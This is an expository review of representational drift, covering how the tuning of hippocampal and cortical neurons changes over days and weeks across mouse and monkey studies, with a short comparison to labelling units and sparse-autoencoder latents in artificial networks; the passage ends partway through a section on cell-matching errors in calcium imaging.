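# Representational drift in cortex and the instability of unit-level codes

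## What is representational drift, and what would it mean for a unit to have a fixed meaning?

Representational drift is a cumulative change, over days or weeks, in how neurons respond to the same thing, without a matching change in the task or the animal's behaviour. For example, a mouse may run a track as well as it did a month earlier while a partly different set of neurons fires. Neuroscientists have reported drift in the hippocampus, which spatial memory depends on, and in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* lists reports from the parietal, olfactory and visual areas of the cortex.

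The finding matters because most neuroscientists describe neurons by what they respond to, as in "place cells" and "face cells". People who study artificial neural networks label components in the same way. A *unit* here is any single element that someone might give such a meaning, whether a biological neuron or a component of an artificial network. If units change what they respond to, the statement "this neuron means X" may be true on Monday and false by the end of the month, which raises the question of what the person who made it was claiming.

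### Tuning, population code and readout

A unit's *tuning* is the relation between its activity and a variable such as a stimulus, a place or an action. The standard example is the place cell. Thompson and Best (1990), in *Long-term stability of the place-field activity of single units*, recorded one in the hippocampus of a rat foraging on a six-arm maze. The cell fired about six times a second in one part of the maze, called its *place field*, and about once every two seconds elsewhere. The experimenter has to decide where the field's edges lie. Thompson and Best divided the maze into squares 5 cm wide and counted a square as part of the field if the cell's firing rate there was more than three standard deviations above its mean. Other laboratories use a lower threshold, so whether a weakly tuned cell counts as having a place field depends partly on the laboratory's choice.

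A single place cell gives little information about where the animal is. Ziv et al. (2013), in *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, imaged place cells in mice that ran back and forth along an 84 cm track. The average place field covered about 27% of the track, and imaging detected activity on an average of only 17% of the mouse's passes through a field. A cell's silence therefore reveals very little about the mouse's position, and its activity narrows that position only to a stretch of about 23 cm. But the fields of many cells overlap and together cover the whole track, and the cells together locate the mouse far better than any one of them. Information carried by the joint activity of many units is called a *population code*.

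The *readout* is the rule that turns that activity into an output. In the brain, it lies in the downstream neurons and the strengths, or weights, of the connections they receive. In the laboratory, it is usually a *decoder*, a statistical procedure that the experimenter fits to the recordings to recover information such as the mouse's position. Ziv et al. used a Bayesian decoder, which calculates the probability of each position given the observed activity. When they trained it on part of a day's data and tested it on the rest, its median error was nearly always under 7 cm. A decoder's success shows that the recorded cells contain the information, but not that the brain extracts it or would use the same rule to do so.

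A *fixed readout* has weights that stay the same once set, while an *adaptive readout* keeps adjusting its weights to follow changes in the population it reads. Experimenters often test for drift by training a fixed decoder on one day and measuring how much worse it does on later days. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* sorts measurements of drift into four groups: how similar cells' firing rates are from day to day, whether a cell's preferred stimulus shifts, whether cells fade in and out of the active population, and how well a fixed decoder keeps performing over time. These measurements can give different results. For example, a cell may keep its preferred place while its firing rate halves, and a decoder may still work after losing many cells. A report that a brain area "drifts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the experimenters measured.

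### How experimenters follow one cell for weeks

The older method is to implant fine wires. A wire close to a neuron picks up its electrical impulses, or spikes, and the experimenter recognises the neuron from day to day by the size and shape of those spikes. Thompson and Best accepted a cell only if its spike amplitude varied by less than 5% within and across sessions. With this method, the experimenter cannot tell a cell that has fallen silent from one that the wire has lost, which matters for the history below. Thompson and Best tested each cell until it stopped firing spontaneously, then moved the electrode to find another.

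Calcium imaging avoids this problem. Ziv et al. used a virus to make neurons produce GCaMP3, a protein that fluoresces more brightly when calcium rises inside the cell, as it does during firing. A thin lens above the hippocampus relayed the light to a microscope weighing less than 2 grams, which they attached to a plate on the mouse's skull for each session. Software identified individual cells and aligned the images from different days. The alignment errors were below one micrometre, and the centres of even the closest cells were at least six micrometres apart. A cell that goes quiet for a week keeps its position in the image, so the experimenter can recognise it if it becomes active again. However, the signal is coarser, since GCaMP3 shows bursts of spikes well but single spikes badly. A later section covers the dispute over whether faults of this kind could produce the appearance of drift.

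### From stable tuning to drift

The expectation of stability developed alongside single-neuron recording. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in the cat's visual cortex by their receptive fields, the patches of the visual scene in which a suitable stimulus makes a neuron respond. With those cells in mind, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) reported a different sort in the rat in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*. Of 76 hippocampal units, eight fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of a small platform, facing a particular way. They proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map. They observed each unit for at least 15 minutes, and most for more than 30, which is long enough to establish what a cell responds to that day but not whether it still responds to the same thing a month later.

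Thompson and Best wrote that virtually every theory of brain function made the basic assumption that neurons' responses are stable, but that hardly anyone had tested it rigorously. They followed ten place cells in five rats for between 6 and 153 days, and every cell kept its field in the same place. However, the sample was small, and it could include only cells that continued to fire. The study therefore showed that place cells that stay active for weeks tend to keep their fields, but its method could not measure how many cells stay active that long.

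The first evidence that a unit's meaning may not be fixed came from mice. Kentros and colleagues (2004) recorded from the same hippocampal cells for several days while different groups of mice did tasks ranging in difficulty from wandering freely to finding a particular spot. Muzzio, Levita and colleagues (2009) summarise the result in *Attention Enhances the Retrieval and Stability of Visuospatial and Olfactory Representations*, writing that place fields were stable only when the task made the mice attend to the layout of the space. Eric Kandel, who worked on both studies, recalls in *Investigating the stability of the place cell map* that the map was gone after 12 to 24 hours in mice left to roam, but became very stable when mice could switch off loud music and lights only by sitting at one particular spot for ten seconds.

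Kandel also suggests why nobody had noticed this before. The early work used rats, which rarely run around without a reason, so experimenters scattered food to make them move, and this drew the rats' attention to their surroundings. Thompson and Best's rats fit this explanation because they had learned to visit each arm of a maze for bait.

Muzzio and colleagues then separated attention to space from general alertness. Two groups of mice dug for food hidden in one of four scented cups. For one group the food stayed in the same place while the scent changed, and for the other it stayed under the same scent while the place changed. Both groups learned equally fast. In the mice that had to remember the place, the correlation between a cell's firing maps in successive sessions rose from 0.18 to 0.35 over three days of training (1 would mean identical maps). In the mice that had to remember the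 scent, it fell from 0.16 to 0.11. The stability of a place cell therefore depended on how the animal was using the information, and even the most stable maps were far from identical across sessions.

Attention could not fully explain drift, because cells also changed how strongly they fired at an unchanged place. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment by Mankin and colleagues in which rats visited the same box eight times over about two days. As time passed, the firing rates of place cells in CA1, a subdivision of the hippocampus, moved steadily further from those of the first visit.

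Ziv et al. followed more cells over more days, tracking between 515 and 1,040 CA1 cells in each of four mice over ten imaging sessions spread across 45 days on a familiar track. About 31% of the cells were active in each session, but which cells were active kept changing. Most cells (57%) were active in only one or two sessions, and fewer than 3% were active in all ten. Of the cells with a place field in one session, about 25% had one again five days later and about 15% thirty days later. When a cell had a place field again, it was nearly always in the same place, with a median shift of 3.5 cm against a median field width of 24 cm.

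This helps explain Thompson and Best's result. Their ten cells were the kind that stay active, and such cells keep their fields. The turnover that Ziv et al. found consists largely of cells dropping out and coming back, which would have looked like lost recordings in a study using wires. Ziv et al. also found that a decoder trained on one day could still place the mouse with a median error of roughly 7 to 13 cm up to thirty days later, but they obtained this figure with cells that had place fields on both days. An experimenter can pick out those cells afterwards, but a downstream neuron cannot select its inputs on day 5 according to which will still be informative on day 35. The result therefore shows that enough information persists, but not how the brain would find it.

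In *Memories aren't static in the brain*, the neurobiologist Daniel Dombeck told Live Science that the paper "blew everyone's mind" and that people had thought the map was stable for 30 or 40 years. Some scientists objected that smells or sounds in the room might have changed between sessions. The debate widened in 2017, when Driscoll and colleagues reported that neurons in the mouse's parietal cortex gradually shift their preferred locations in a maze, a stronger kind of change than neurons dropping in and out of the map.

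The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes an April 2023 meeting at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, where roughly 100 neuroscientists voted with magnets on what drift was. Before the talks, five of them attributed it mainly to measurement artefacts or to poor analysis and weak statistics. By the end, nobody was still sure of that. Researchers agreed that something changes, but not on what to call it. David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health objected that the term lumps together quite different processes in different systems, and that constant responses may be the wrong thing to expect of a brain.

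Since then, the objection about changing surroundings has lost some of its force. Touchstone (2025) reports that a team from Northwestern University and the University of Illinois found that the active cells in the mouse hippocampus still change when the path and surrounding conditions stay identical. Recent papers mostly accept that drift occurs and examine its causes and consequences. *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reports that, by several population-level measures, hippocampal maps of one environment made at different times can differ as much as maps of two different environments, although a minority of cells can hold their tuning for months.

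### Units in artificial networks

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple elements. A *hidden neuron* is an element between the input and the output. It multiplies each activity it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's errors. The *random seed* is the number that determines the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end with nearly the same performance but quite different weights. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can follow a hidden neuron through training, much as Ziv et al. followed a cell over 45 days.

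Researchers label hidden neurons by looking at which inputs activate them most. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label well, so researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an *SAE latent*, and researchers label latents the same way they label neurons. A latent depends on two training runs, the model's and the autoencoder's, so its label may no longer apply if either one changes.

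The problems of measuring drift in the brain are largely absent in artificial neural networks. An experimenter can record every unit, present exactly the same inputs at every checkpoint, and never lose a unit because an electrode has moved.

### What a label on a unit can claim

Someone who writes "this unit means X" may be making one or more of three claims. The first is that the unit now responds strongly to X and weakly or not at all to other things. The second is that it will still do so next month or after further training. The third is that a unit in another brain or training run does the same job. People rarely say which of these they mean, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

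If a cell in the experiment of Ziv et al. has a place field in the middle of the track on day 5, that day's recordings support a claim about what the cell responds to at that time. The claim depends on the threshold for a place field and covers only the conditions that the experimenters tried. Those conditions matter because a cell may respond to more than place. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's clearest unit, for example, fired at its preferred place only while a hand was holding the rat in a certain way.

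The label is less reliable as a claim about the future. The cell has about a 15% chance of having a place field at all on day 35, so the label is probably wrong if it means that the cell will signal the middle of the track next month. The label is probably right that the cell won't signal another part of that track, because place fields that return seldom move. Even that weaker prediction is doubtful in the parietal cortex, where preferred locations themselves shift.

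The experiment does not pair cells in one mouse with cells in another. The share of cells with place fields stayed constant from day to day, as did the spread of those fields in position and width. It is reasonable to expect similar statistics in another mouse without expecting to find the same cell there.

Representational drift bears on the claim about the future, and comparing checkpoints of an artificial network tests the same claim. Unlike the brain, an artificial network stops changing when training stops. The same input then produces the same activation, so a correct label stays correct until someone trains the network further. Comparing runs with different seeds bears on the claim about counterparts. Neither kind of evidence refutes the claim about the present, since a cell that has lost its place field by day 35 still had one on day 5.

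People sometimes also use "means" to imply that the rest of the brain or network uses the unit's activity as a sign of X. Establishing this requires an intervention, not just evidence that the unit responds selectively to X. In *ablation*, for example, the experimenter removes or silences units and looks for what fails.

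## How much does the tuning of single cortical neurons change over days and weeks?

Ziv et al. found that hippocampal cells kept dropping out of the active population, but a cell that regained a place field nearly always regained the old one. Cortical neurons can change more. In the olfactory cortex, hardly any neuron responds after a month as it did at the start, while in the visual cortex, most neurons tuned to the orientation of a striped pattern keep that tuning for weeks. Cortical drift has no single rate, and part of the disagreement over how stable the cortex is comes from comparing experiments that measured different properties in animals doing different things.

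### Parietal neurons in a familiar maze

Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, trained mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The walls at the start of the stem were either white or black, but further along they looked the same on every trial. At the junction, the mouse earned a reward by turning left if it had seen white and right if it had seen black. Five mice performed this task almost perfectly for weeks, even on the first few trials of each day, so they were not forgetting the rule overnight and relearning it. Meanwhile, the researchers imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links sensation and action, on nearly every day for about a month.

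Driscoll and colleagues tested whether mice need this area for the task, since changes in it would be less puzzling if they did not. In a separate group of four mice, they used light to switch on inhibitory neurons, which silenced the surrounding excitatory neurons on some trials. Correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance, and silencing had a similar effect weeks after the mice had mastered the task. Silencing during the first half of the trial impaired performance, but silencing during the second half had no significant effect, which suggests that the area helps turn the sight of the cue into a decision about where to go. The researchers note that the silencing may have spread to neighbouring tissue. The experiment also can't show that the mice rely on the particular neurons whose tuning changes, only that they rely on the area.

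On any given day, the neurons fired in a sequence that covered the whole trial, some near the start of the maze and others further along. Driscoll and colleagues sorted the neurons by the position of their activity peaks on one day and found that, when they kept this order for other days, the sequence became disordered. Over several weeks, the chance that a neuron still had a peak within 70 cm of its old one fell towards the level expected if the neurons' identities were shuffled. Some neurons lost their peaks, and the peaks of others moved. But neurons without a peak gained one at a roughly constant rate, and the share of active neurons with a peak stayed the same from day to day.

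The researchers then asked how well each neuron's activity alone predicted whether the mouse was on a white-left or a black-right trial. On a given day, about 29% of the active neurons predicted the trial type better than chance. Only about 2% of these did so on every day the researchers could identify them, and a large majority did so on fewer than half of those days.

The 2% figure overstates the instability somewhat, because a weakly informative neuron will fail a significance test on some days through noise alone, and more tests give it more chances to fail. Better evidence of instability is that a neuron informative on one day was less likely to be informative on a later day as the interval between the two days grew. Random measurement noise would not produce this pattern, because it should affect a comparison over two days as much as one over twenty.

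Only 4.7% of neurons reversed their preference, going from firing significantly more on one type of trial to firing significantly more on the other. Shuffling neuron identities would have given 45 to 50%, and noise within a single day gave 1.4%. Neurons mostly gained or lost selectivity for trial type, a milder change that explains why a fixed decoder kept some of its accuracy across days.

Parietal neurons rarely respond to only one variable, so a change in how the mouse runs could look like a change in a neuron's response to the maze. To separate the two, Driscoll and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each neuron, predicting its activity from the mouse's running, its position, the trial type, the rewards and the pauses between trials. The model fitted significantly for about 58% of neurons. They then used the model from one day to predict activity on other days. After about 20 days,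 a neuron that the model had described well was more likely to have lost or switched its relationship to these variables than to have kept it. Of the 690 neurons identified on at least 15 days, about 7% kept a consistent relationship over intervals of 10 to 20 days.

In this experiment, the least consistent neurons tended to carry more information about trial type and maze position than the most consistent ones. Choosing neurons to label by how clearly they respond to the task would therefore often favor the less stable ones. The changes were partly predictable, since a neuron that had kept the same relationship to the task for two or more days was more likely to keep it than one that had held it for only a day.

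Two of the mice later learned a third cue and then a fourth. After a new cue appeared, tuning changed slightly faster within a session, but the rate of change from day to day stayed about the same. The neurons that responded to a new cue were more likely than a random sample to have responded to the old cues within the previous ten days. Neurons already active in the task thus seem to acquire new associations as well, although two mice are weak evidence for a general rule.

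Driscoll and colleagues suspected that the drift they had found might be specific to association areas, where flexibility is useful, and that areas closer to the senses would need more stability. Earlier studies of sensory cortex supported this view, as they had mostly found stable tuning or only subtle shifts.

### Odours in the olfactory cortex

The piriform cortex is the first cortical stage for smell, and many researchers had assumed that the pattern of active neurons there determines which odour an animal perceives. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues recorded from the same 379 piriform neurons across six mice for 32 days, using fine silicon probes cemented to the skull (*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, a 2020 preprint published in *Nature* in 2021). Every eighth day they presented four or eight odours, seven times each. The odours had no significance for the mice,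 and the mice had no task to perform.

Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses to the set of odours over the 32 days, while the others gained or lost responses. Within a day, one set of measurements of the size of each neuron's response to each odour accounted for 94% of the variation in another. For measurements taken eight days apart the figure was 52%, and for those taken 32 days apart it was 8%. After 32 days, a classifier trained on the first day could hardly identify the odours. When it was given only the spikes from the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff, its accuracy fell from 74% to 33%, where guessing would have given 25%.

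Schoonover and colleagues also measured how fast the population's response changed. One can picture the responses of many neurons to one odour as an arrow in a space with one axis for each neuron. The angle between the arrows from two days is zero if the same neurons respond in the same proportions, and 90 degrees if the two patterns are unrelated. After subtracting the trial-to-trial variation within a day, the researchers estimated that the arrows turned by about 1.3 degrees per day. A curve fitted to the angles levelled off at 89.4 degrees, which would leave almost nothing of the original pattern. That limit is an extrapolation beyond the 32 days they recorded, but the recordings give no sign that any part of the pattern stays stable.

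As in the parietal cortex, population-level measures hardly changed. The share of neurons that responded to an odour was the same at the end as at the beginning, and a classifier trained and tested on the same day did only slightly worse in later sessions.

Pairing an odour with a foot shock did not measurably slow drift in the piriform cortex. Schoonover and colleagues trained five mice this way, and the mice kept retreating from the odour for the rest of the experiment. The pattern of neural activity it evoked still rotated by 1.2 degrees per day, against 1.0 for neutral odours, a difference well within the noise. In the hippocampus, by contrast, Muzzio and colleagues had found that place cells were more stable when the mouse needed to attend to places. Schoonover and colleagues did not silence the piriform cortex, so it is unclear whether the mice used it to recognise the dangerous odour.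 They took the drift as a reason to question the region's role in identifying odours.

Familiarity did slow drift. When mice smelled a set of odours every day, the patterns for those odours turned by 0.4 degrees per day, compared with 0.9 degrees for unfamiliar odours in the same neurons and sessions. In another experiment the daily exposure stopped after 16 days, and the patterns for the familiar odours then drifted as fast as those for the others, so the exposure has to continue to have an effect. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* cites studies of hippocampal place cells in which experience instead made spatial tuning less stable.

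Downstream neurons could still interpret a drifting code if its *representational geometry*, the pattern of similarities between the population's responses to different stimuli, survived. If lemon and orange activate overlapping groups of neurons today, and different groups with the same degree of overlap next month, the geometry is preserved. In the piriform cortex, however, the geometry also changed. The similarities between odours gradually moved away from those of the first day, towards the level obtained by shuffling the odours' names. But Schoonover and colleagues had chosen odours to be as diverse as possible. Earlier work had found that individual mice shared a pattern of similarities for closely related odours but not for unrelated ones, so these odours may have had little geometry to preserve.

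It is unsettled whether the drift begins in the cortex. The piriform cortex gets its input from the olfactory bulb, and *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses there over months, both in single neurons and in the population. In *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed existing recordings of the bulb's output neurons in mice that smelled the same odours over seven to nine days, and they did find drift. They use the term for a slow rotation of the plane containing the responses to a pair of odours, and they treat the weakening of responses with repetition separately. The relative geometry of the responses persisted. The disagreement between the two papers may be smaller than it seems, since "relatively stable" responses could still rotate slowly. If the bulb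 does drift, it could cause some of the change in the piriform cortex, but as Zheng and colleagues note, nobody yet knows how much.

### Gratings and natural movies in the visual cortex

In the visual cortex, a neuron's responses can stay stable for one stimulus while changing for another. In *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, Marks and Goard (2021) showed twelve mice drifting gratings and a natural movie about once a week for five to seven weeks. The gratings, the standard stimulus for this area, were moving stripes at twelve orientations. The movie lasted 30 seconds and was repeated 30 times per session. The mice watched passively, and the researchers analysed only neurons that they could recognise in every session included in the analysis.

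Tuning to gratings hardly changed. Of the neurons tuned to orientation in the first session, 96% still preferred the same orientation, or an adjacent one in the sequence, four to six weeks later. During the movie, neurons fired at certain moments, and over the weeks some of these response peaks disappeared while new ones appeared. Some of these changes happened abruptly between two sessions, but many were gradual.

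To compare the two stimuli, Marks and Goard needed a measure that took account of how reliable a neuron was in the first place. They correlated its responses on different trials within one session (*w*) and on trials from different sessions (*b*), and calculated

(*w* − *b*) / (*w* + *b*).

The score is 0 for a neuron that responds as consistently across weeks as within a day, and it approaches 1 for a neuron whose responses are consistent within a day but unrelated across days. A neuron with a correlation of 0.6 within a session and 0.3 between sessions would score one third. In every later session, the average score was significantly higher for the movie than for the gratings. The comparison used neurons that responded to both stimuli, about 20% of the total, so the difference cannot come from sampling stable neurons for the gratings and different, unstable ones for the movie.

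Marks and Goard also tested whether their methods explained why responses to the movie were less stable than responses to the gratings. The gratings had been separated by grey pauses while the movie ran continuously, so they cut the movie into short pieces and showed the gratings without pauses. The movie responses were still less stable. They also repeated the experiment with a gentler surgery that thins the skull instead of opening it, in case inflammation under the window was rewiring the cortex, and found a similar difference.

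However, the effect varied between animals. The gap between the two stimuli grew over the weeks in six of the twelve mice. In three others, the movie responses scored worse from the start but the gap did not widen, which is weak evidence for drift because drift by definition accumulates. In the remaining three, the difference was small or not significant.

*Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex* (Deitch, Rubin and Ziv, 2021) addresses a related question using a much larger set of public recordings from the Allen Institute. The set consists of calcium imaging of nearly 60,000 neurons in six visual areas, with three sessions per mouse on different days, and electrical recordings of nearly 100,000 neurons in 58 mice, with one session per mouse. The paper focuses on responses to natural movies.

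Deitch and colleagues measured changes in a neuron's overall firing rate separately from changes in its tuning, meaning the moments in a movie at which it fires. They found both kinds of change, and the two were largely independent. Across days, the pattern of firing rates in the population became clearly less similar as the interval between recordings grew, whereas the similarity of tuning showed only a modest downward trend. Firing rates also drifted when the screen was blank, which suggests that some neurons become more or less excitable over time. When the stimuli were gratings, firing rates changed over tens of minutes, but tuning in most areas did not.

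This helps interpret the results of Marks and Goard. For gratings, the shape of a neuron's tuning, such as a preference for vertical stripes, is more durable than the strength of its response. Knowing a neuron's tuning and response today therefore predicts less reliably how strongly it will respond to the same stimulus next week, or whether it will be among the most active neurons, than which stimulus it will prefer.

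The analysis is also evidence against the idea that drift increases with distance from the senses. The primary visual cortex was consistently less stable than the lateromedial area, which receives its output, and there was a similar difference between two visual regions of the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex. Noisier neurons in the lower regions are an unlikely explanation, because Deitch and colleagues chose pairs of regions that responded to movies with similar reliability.

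The data are limited evidence about changes over weeks, because each mouse had only three sessions from which to estimate a trend, and some of the drift appeared between repetitions of the movie only seconds or minutes apart. The researchers acknowledge that this faster drift may have a quite different cause from drift over a month.

Deitch and colleagues compared the activity of the whole population at each moment of the movie with its activity at every other moment. The resulting table of similarities, which describes the geometry of the population's responses, stayed much the same across days while the individual responses drifted. It was also similar from one group of mice to another. To get enough neurons, they pooled recordings from many animals into what they call pseudo-mice, and the table became more stable as they included more neurons. The geometry might therefore be less stable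 in a small population in a single brain. The stimuli may also partly explain the contrast with the piriform cortex, because neighbouring moments of a movie resemble each other more than deliberately unrelated odours do.

### Do different areas drift together?

These experiments mostly compare areas across different mice. If each area drifts independently, a neuron in one area has to function despite unrelated changes in its inputs from several others. If the areas drift together, a shared cause or some form of coordination becomes more likely.

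In the June 2026 preprint *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues recorded simultaneously from the visual, somatosensory and motor cortex and the retrosplenial cortex, which contributes to navigation. Their microscope covered much of the upper surface of the cortex but was too heavy for a mouse to carry, so a robotic arm carried it and moved with the animal along a fixed path through a figure-8 maze. Six mice did up to 14 sessions each over 47 days, and the researchers identified over 110,000 neurons across the four regions.

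The researchers divided the maze into 36 segments and compared the population's activity in each segment across sessions. The average correlation was 0.47 between adjacent sessions and 0.12 between the most distant ones. The decline followed an exponential curve with a time constant of about nine and a half sessions, or roughly 33 days at the average spacing between sessions. The four regions differed in how precisely their neurons signalled position, but their time constants were nearly identical, ranging from 9.1 to 9.9 sessions.

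Regions can change at similar rates without sharing a common process. Peters and colleagues therefore tested whether regions deviated from the curve together, for example whether the motor cortex also changed more than expected between two sessions when the visual cortex did. The deviations were positively correlated in all 33 comparisons between regions, with an average correlation of 0.66. The average was still 0.58 after the researchers removed the part associated with changes in the mice's movements.

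This pattern may not reflect coordination inside the brain. A single microscope recorded all four regions and the software aligned each session's image as a whole, so a poor image or alignment on one day would lower the similarity in every region at once. The reward also moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session. Any effect of that move on the neurons would appear in all regions together, and it would not count as drift, because the definition excludes changes in the task. The researchers could match about half the cells between any two sessions and roughly 7% across all 14, so most of the 110,000 neurons were not tracked for the full 47 days.

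The geometry was again much more stable than the neurons. The pattern of similarities between places in the maze correlated at 0.96 between sessions on average and declined by only 3.5% from the closest sessions to the most distant. Rotating the space of population activity, with one rotation fitted to each pair of sessions, raised the average correlation between their activity patterns from 0.33 to 0.98. A fit this flexible improves the match even for scrambled data, but there the correlation reached only 0.50. A stable geometry does not prove that the same neurons changed their tuning, however, because an experimenter can calculate it from each day's neurons without knowing which of them correspond to which. It would look equally stable if the software had matched the wrong cells.

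### Neurons that keep their tuning

Marks and Goard note that many studies of the motor cortex find highly stable representations of movement, whereas others find that the tuning of individual neurons is unstable even though the ensemble is stable.

Some of the strongest evidence for stability comes from a well-practised skill. When rats must press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water, each develops its own routine and repeats it for a long time. Neurons in the motor cortex and in the striatum, a deeper structure that helps control such skills, fire at much the same points in the routine for weeks. Their activity still drifts slowly, and part of this drift accompanies small changes in the movement itself, a possible explanation discussed in the next section. The neurons are similarly stable when the rats shake themselves like wet dogs, an unlearned behaviour.

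This result may differ from the drift in motor cortex in Peters and colleagues' maze experiment because the two kinds of experiment measured different kinds of tuning. In the maze, the researchers measured how activity varied with the mouse's position, in segments about 4.5 cm long. With the lever, they could align each spike to a movement that lasts about a second. A motor neuron might keep a constant relation to a particular forelimb movement while its relation to places in a maze appears and disappears. The experiments also used different recording methods and sampled different layers of cortex, and no experiment has yet compared both kinds of tuning in the same motor neurons over weeks.

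The other main evidence for stability comes from monkeys. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, respond selectively to complex images such as faces and objects. In *Long-Term Stability of Visual Pattern Selective Responses of Monkey Temporal Lobe Neurons*, Bondar, Leopold and colleagues (2009) implanted microwires in two monkeys to test whether these neurons' selectivity changes as the animal sees new things. Across a large set of images, the neurons kept their selectivity for as long as the researchers could record from the same cell, sometimes for more than two weeks. Both the strength of their responses and the timing of their spikes remained stable. The timing result matters because calcium imaging, the source of most reports of drift, is too slow to capture fine timing. If a neuron's firing rate changed but its spike timing still carried the same information,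 an imaging experiment would detect only the change in rate.

Later work followed face-selective cells for longer. *Progressive neuronal plasticity in primate visual cortex during stimulus familiarization* tracked 139 neurons in two monkeys for between 7 and 37 days. The neurons were in a face patch, a small region where most neurons respond more to faces than to other objects, and 84% of those tracked were face-selective. The study examined how responses change as new images become familiar. On the first day, the population responded more strongly to new images than to familiar ones. A neuron can thus be a "face cell" while its response to a particular face depends on how often the monkey has seen it, so the broad label is likely to stay accurate for longer than a narrower one.

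Some of the stability in such recordings may come from how experimenters decide that they have the same neuron. *Audiovisual integration in macaque face patch neurons* showed monkeys a fixed "fingerprinting" set of faces, objects and scenes every day and used each neuron's responses to confirm its identity across sessions. This helps avoid confusing one neuron with another, but a neuron whose preferences really had changed overnight could be mistaken for a different neuron and excluded, making the remaining sample look more stable. Thompson and Best's study of place cells had a similar problem, because a cell had to keep firing to stay in the sample. Marks and Goard add that electrodes inserted blindly probably oversample highly active neurons, which could also give a biased impression of stability.

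In the stable cases, the experimenter tests the neuron with a variable it seems specialised for, such as the orientation of an edge, the category of an image or a phase of a practised movement. Neurons look less stable when the variable is an arbitrary odour, a moment in a film or a position in a learned maze. The recording method cannot be the whole explanation for the difference, because Schoonover and colleagues also used electrodes and found almost complete turnover. Species does not explain it either, because neurons in the visual cortex of mice keep their orientation tuning for weeks. However, the pattern comes from only a handful of experiments, which differ in too many other ways to test it.

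The table compares the main findings. Its entry for motor cortex gives the range of earlier results, since these do not agree.

| Area | Study | Task or stimulus | Duration | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parietal cortex, mouse | Driscoll and colleagues | Virtual T-maze with a learned rule | About a month | Which neurons had activity peaks and which predicted trial type | Performance; the share of neurons with a peak |
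| Piriform cortex, mouse | Schoonover and colleagues | Odours, mostly without a task | 32 days | Nearly all neurons' odour responses; similarities between unrelated odours | The share of neurons responding to an odour; avoidance of the odour paired with shock |
| Olfactory bulb, mouse | Zheng and colleagues | Repeated odours | 7 to 9 days | Strength of response; the plane containing the responses | Relative geometry of the responses |
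| Primary visual cortex, mouse | Marks and Goard | Gratings and a natural movie | 5 to 7 weeks | Responses to moments in the movie | Preferred orientation |
| Six visual areas, mouse | Deitch and colleagues | Natural movies | Minutes to days | Firing rates and, to a lesser degree, tuning | Similarities between population responses to different moments |
| Visual, somatosensory, motor and retrosplenial cortex, mouse | Peters and colleagues | Figure-8 maze | 47 days | Spatial tuning, at similar rates in all four regions | Similarities between population responses to different places |
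| Motor cortex | Earlier work summarised by Marks and Goard | Movements | Various | Single neurons' tuning, in some studies | Single neurons' tuning in many studies; the ensemble's representation in others |
| Inferotemporal cortex, monkey | Bondar and colleagues | Viewing images | Sometimes over two weeks | No loss of selectivity found | Selectivity in response strength and spike timing |

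## Could recording errors or changes in behaviour explain the drift?

A neuron's tuning can appear to change when it has not. The software may have mislabelled a neighbouring neuron as the original, or the mouse may have been more alert on one day than on another or looking at a different part of the screen. Sceptics have proposed all three as explanations for drift, and experimenters can test each one.

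### Matching the wrong cells

In calcium imaging, experimenters match cells across days by position and shape. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* describes one such procedure. Software shifts each session's image to align its cell centres as closely as possible with those of the first session. It then compares the outlines of cells from different sessions that lie within 14 micrometres of each other. Two outlines of the same cell are usually very similar, while those of neighbouring cells match less well, so the similarity scores form two overlapping groups. The software uses these groups to calculate the probability that a pair is one cell, and the experimenters accept pairs above 50%. The same calculation estimates how often the matches are wrong.

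Mistaking two different cells for the same one makes it look as if one cell has changed its tuning. Failing to recognise a cell when it reappears in a later session makes it look as if one cell has fallen silent and another has become active, which resembles the turnover that Ziv et al. found in the hippocampus.

In most of the experiments described above, similarity kept falling as the interval grew. Matching errors that were equally common at every interval could not explain this, and neither could random noise. Matching errors could produce the same decline only if they became more frequent over time, which is possible because tissue moves and images deteriorate. Peden-Asarch, Honan and colleagues (2026) say in *Stars2Cells* that existing matching tools get worse over repeated sessions, though they make this claim while introducing a tool of their own.

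A small vertical shift is a particular problem because the microscope images a thin slice of tissue and may capture different cells the next day. In *Long-term stability of cortical ensembles*, the experimenters imaged the mouse visual cortex at three depths, 5 micrometres apart, and merged the images, so a cell that had moved slightly up or down would still appear.

Experimenters can also make matching errors on purpose to see what they look like. *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons* describes two such controls. In one, the researchers shuffled the list of matched cells, and in the other they replaced every neuron in one session with its closest neighbour. The second is a stricter test because the software is most likely to mistake a neuron for its closest neighbour.

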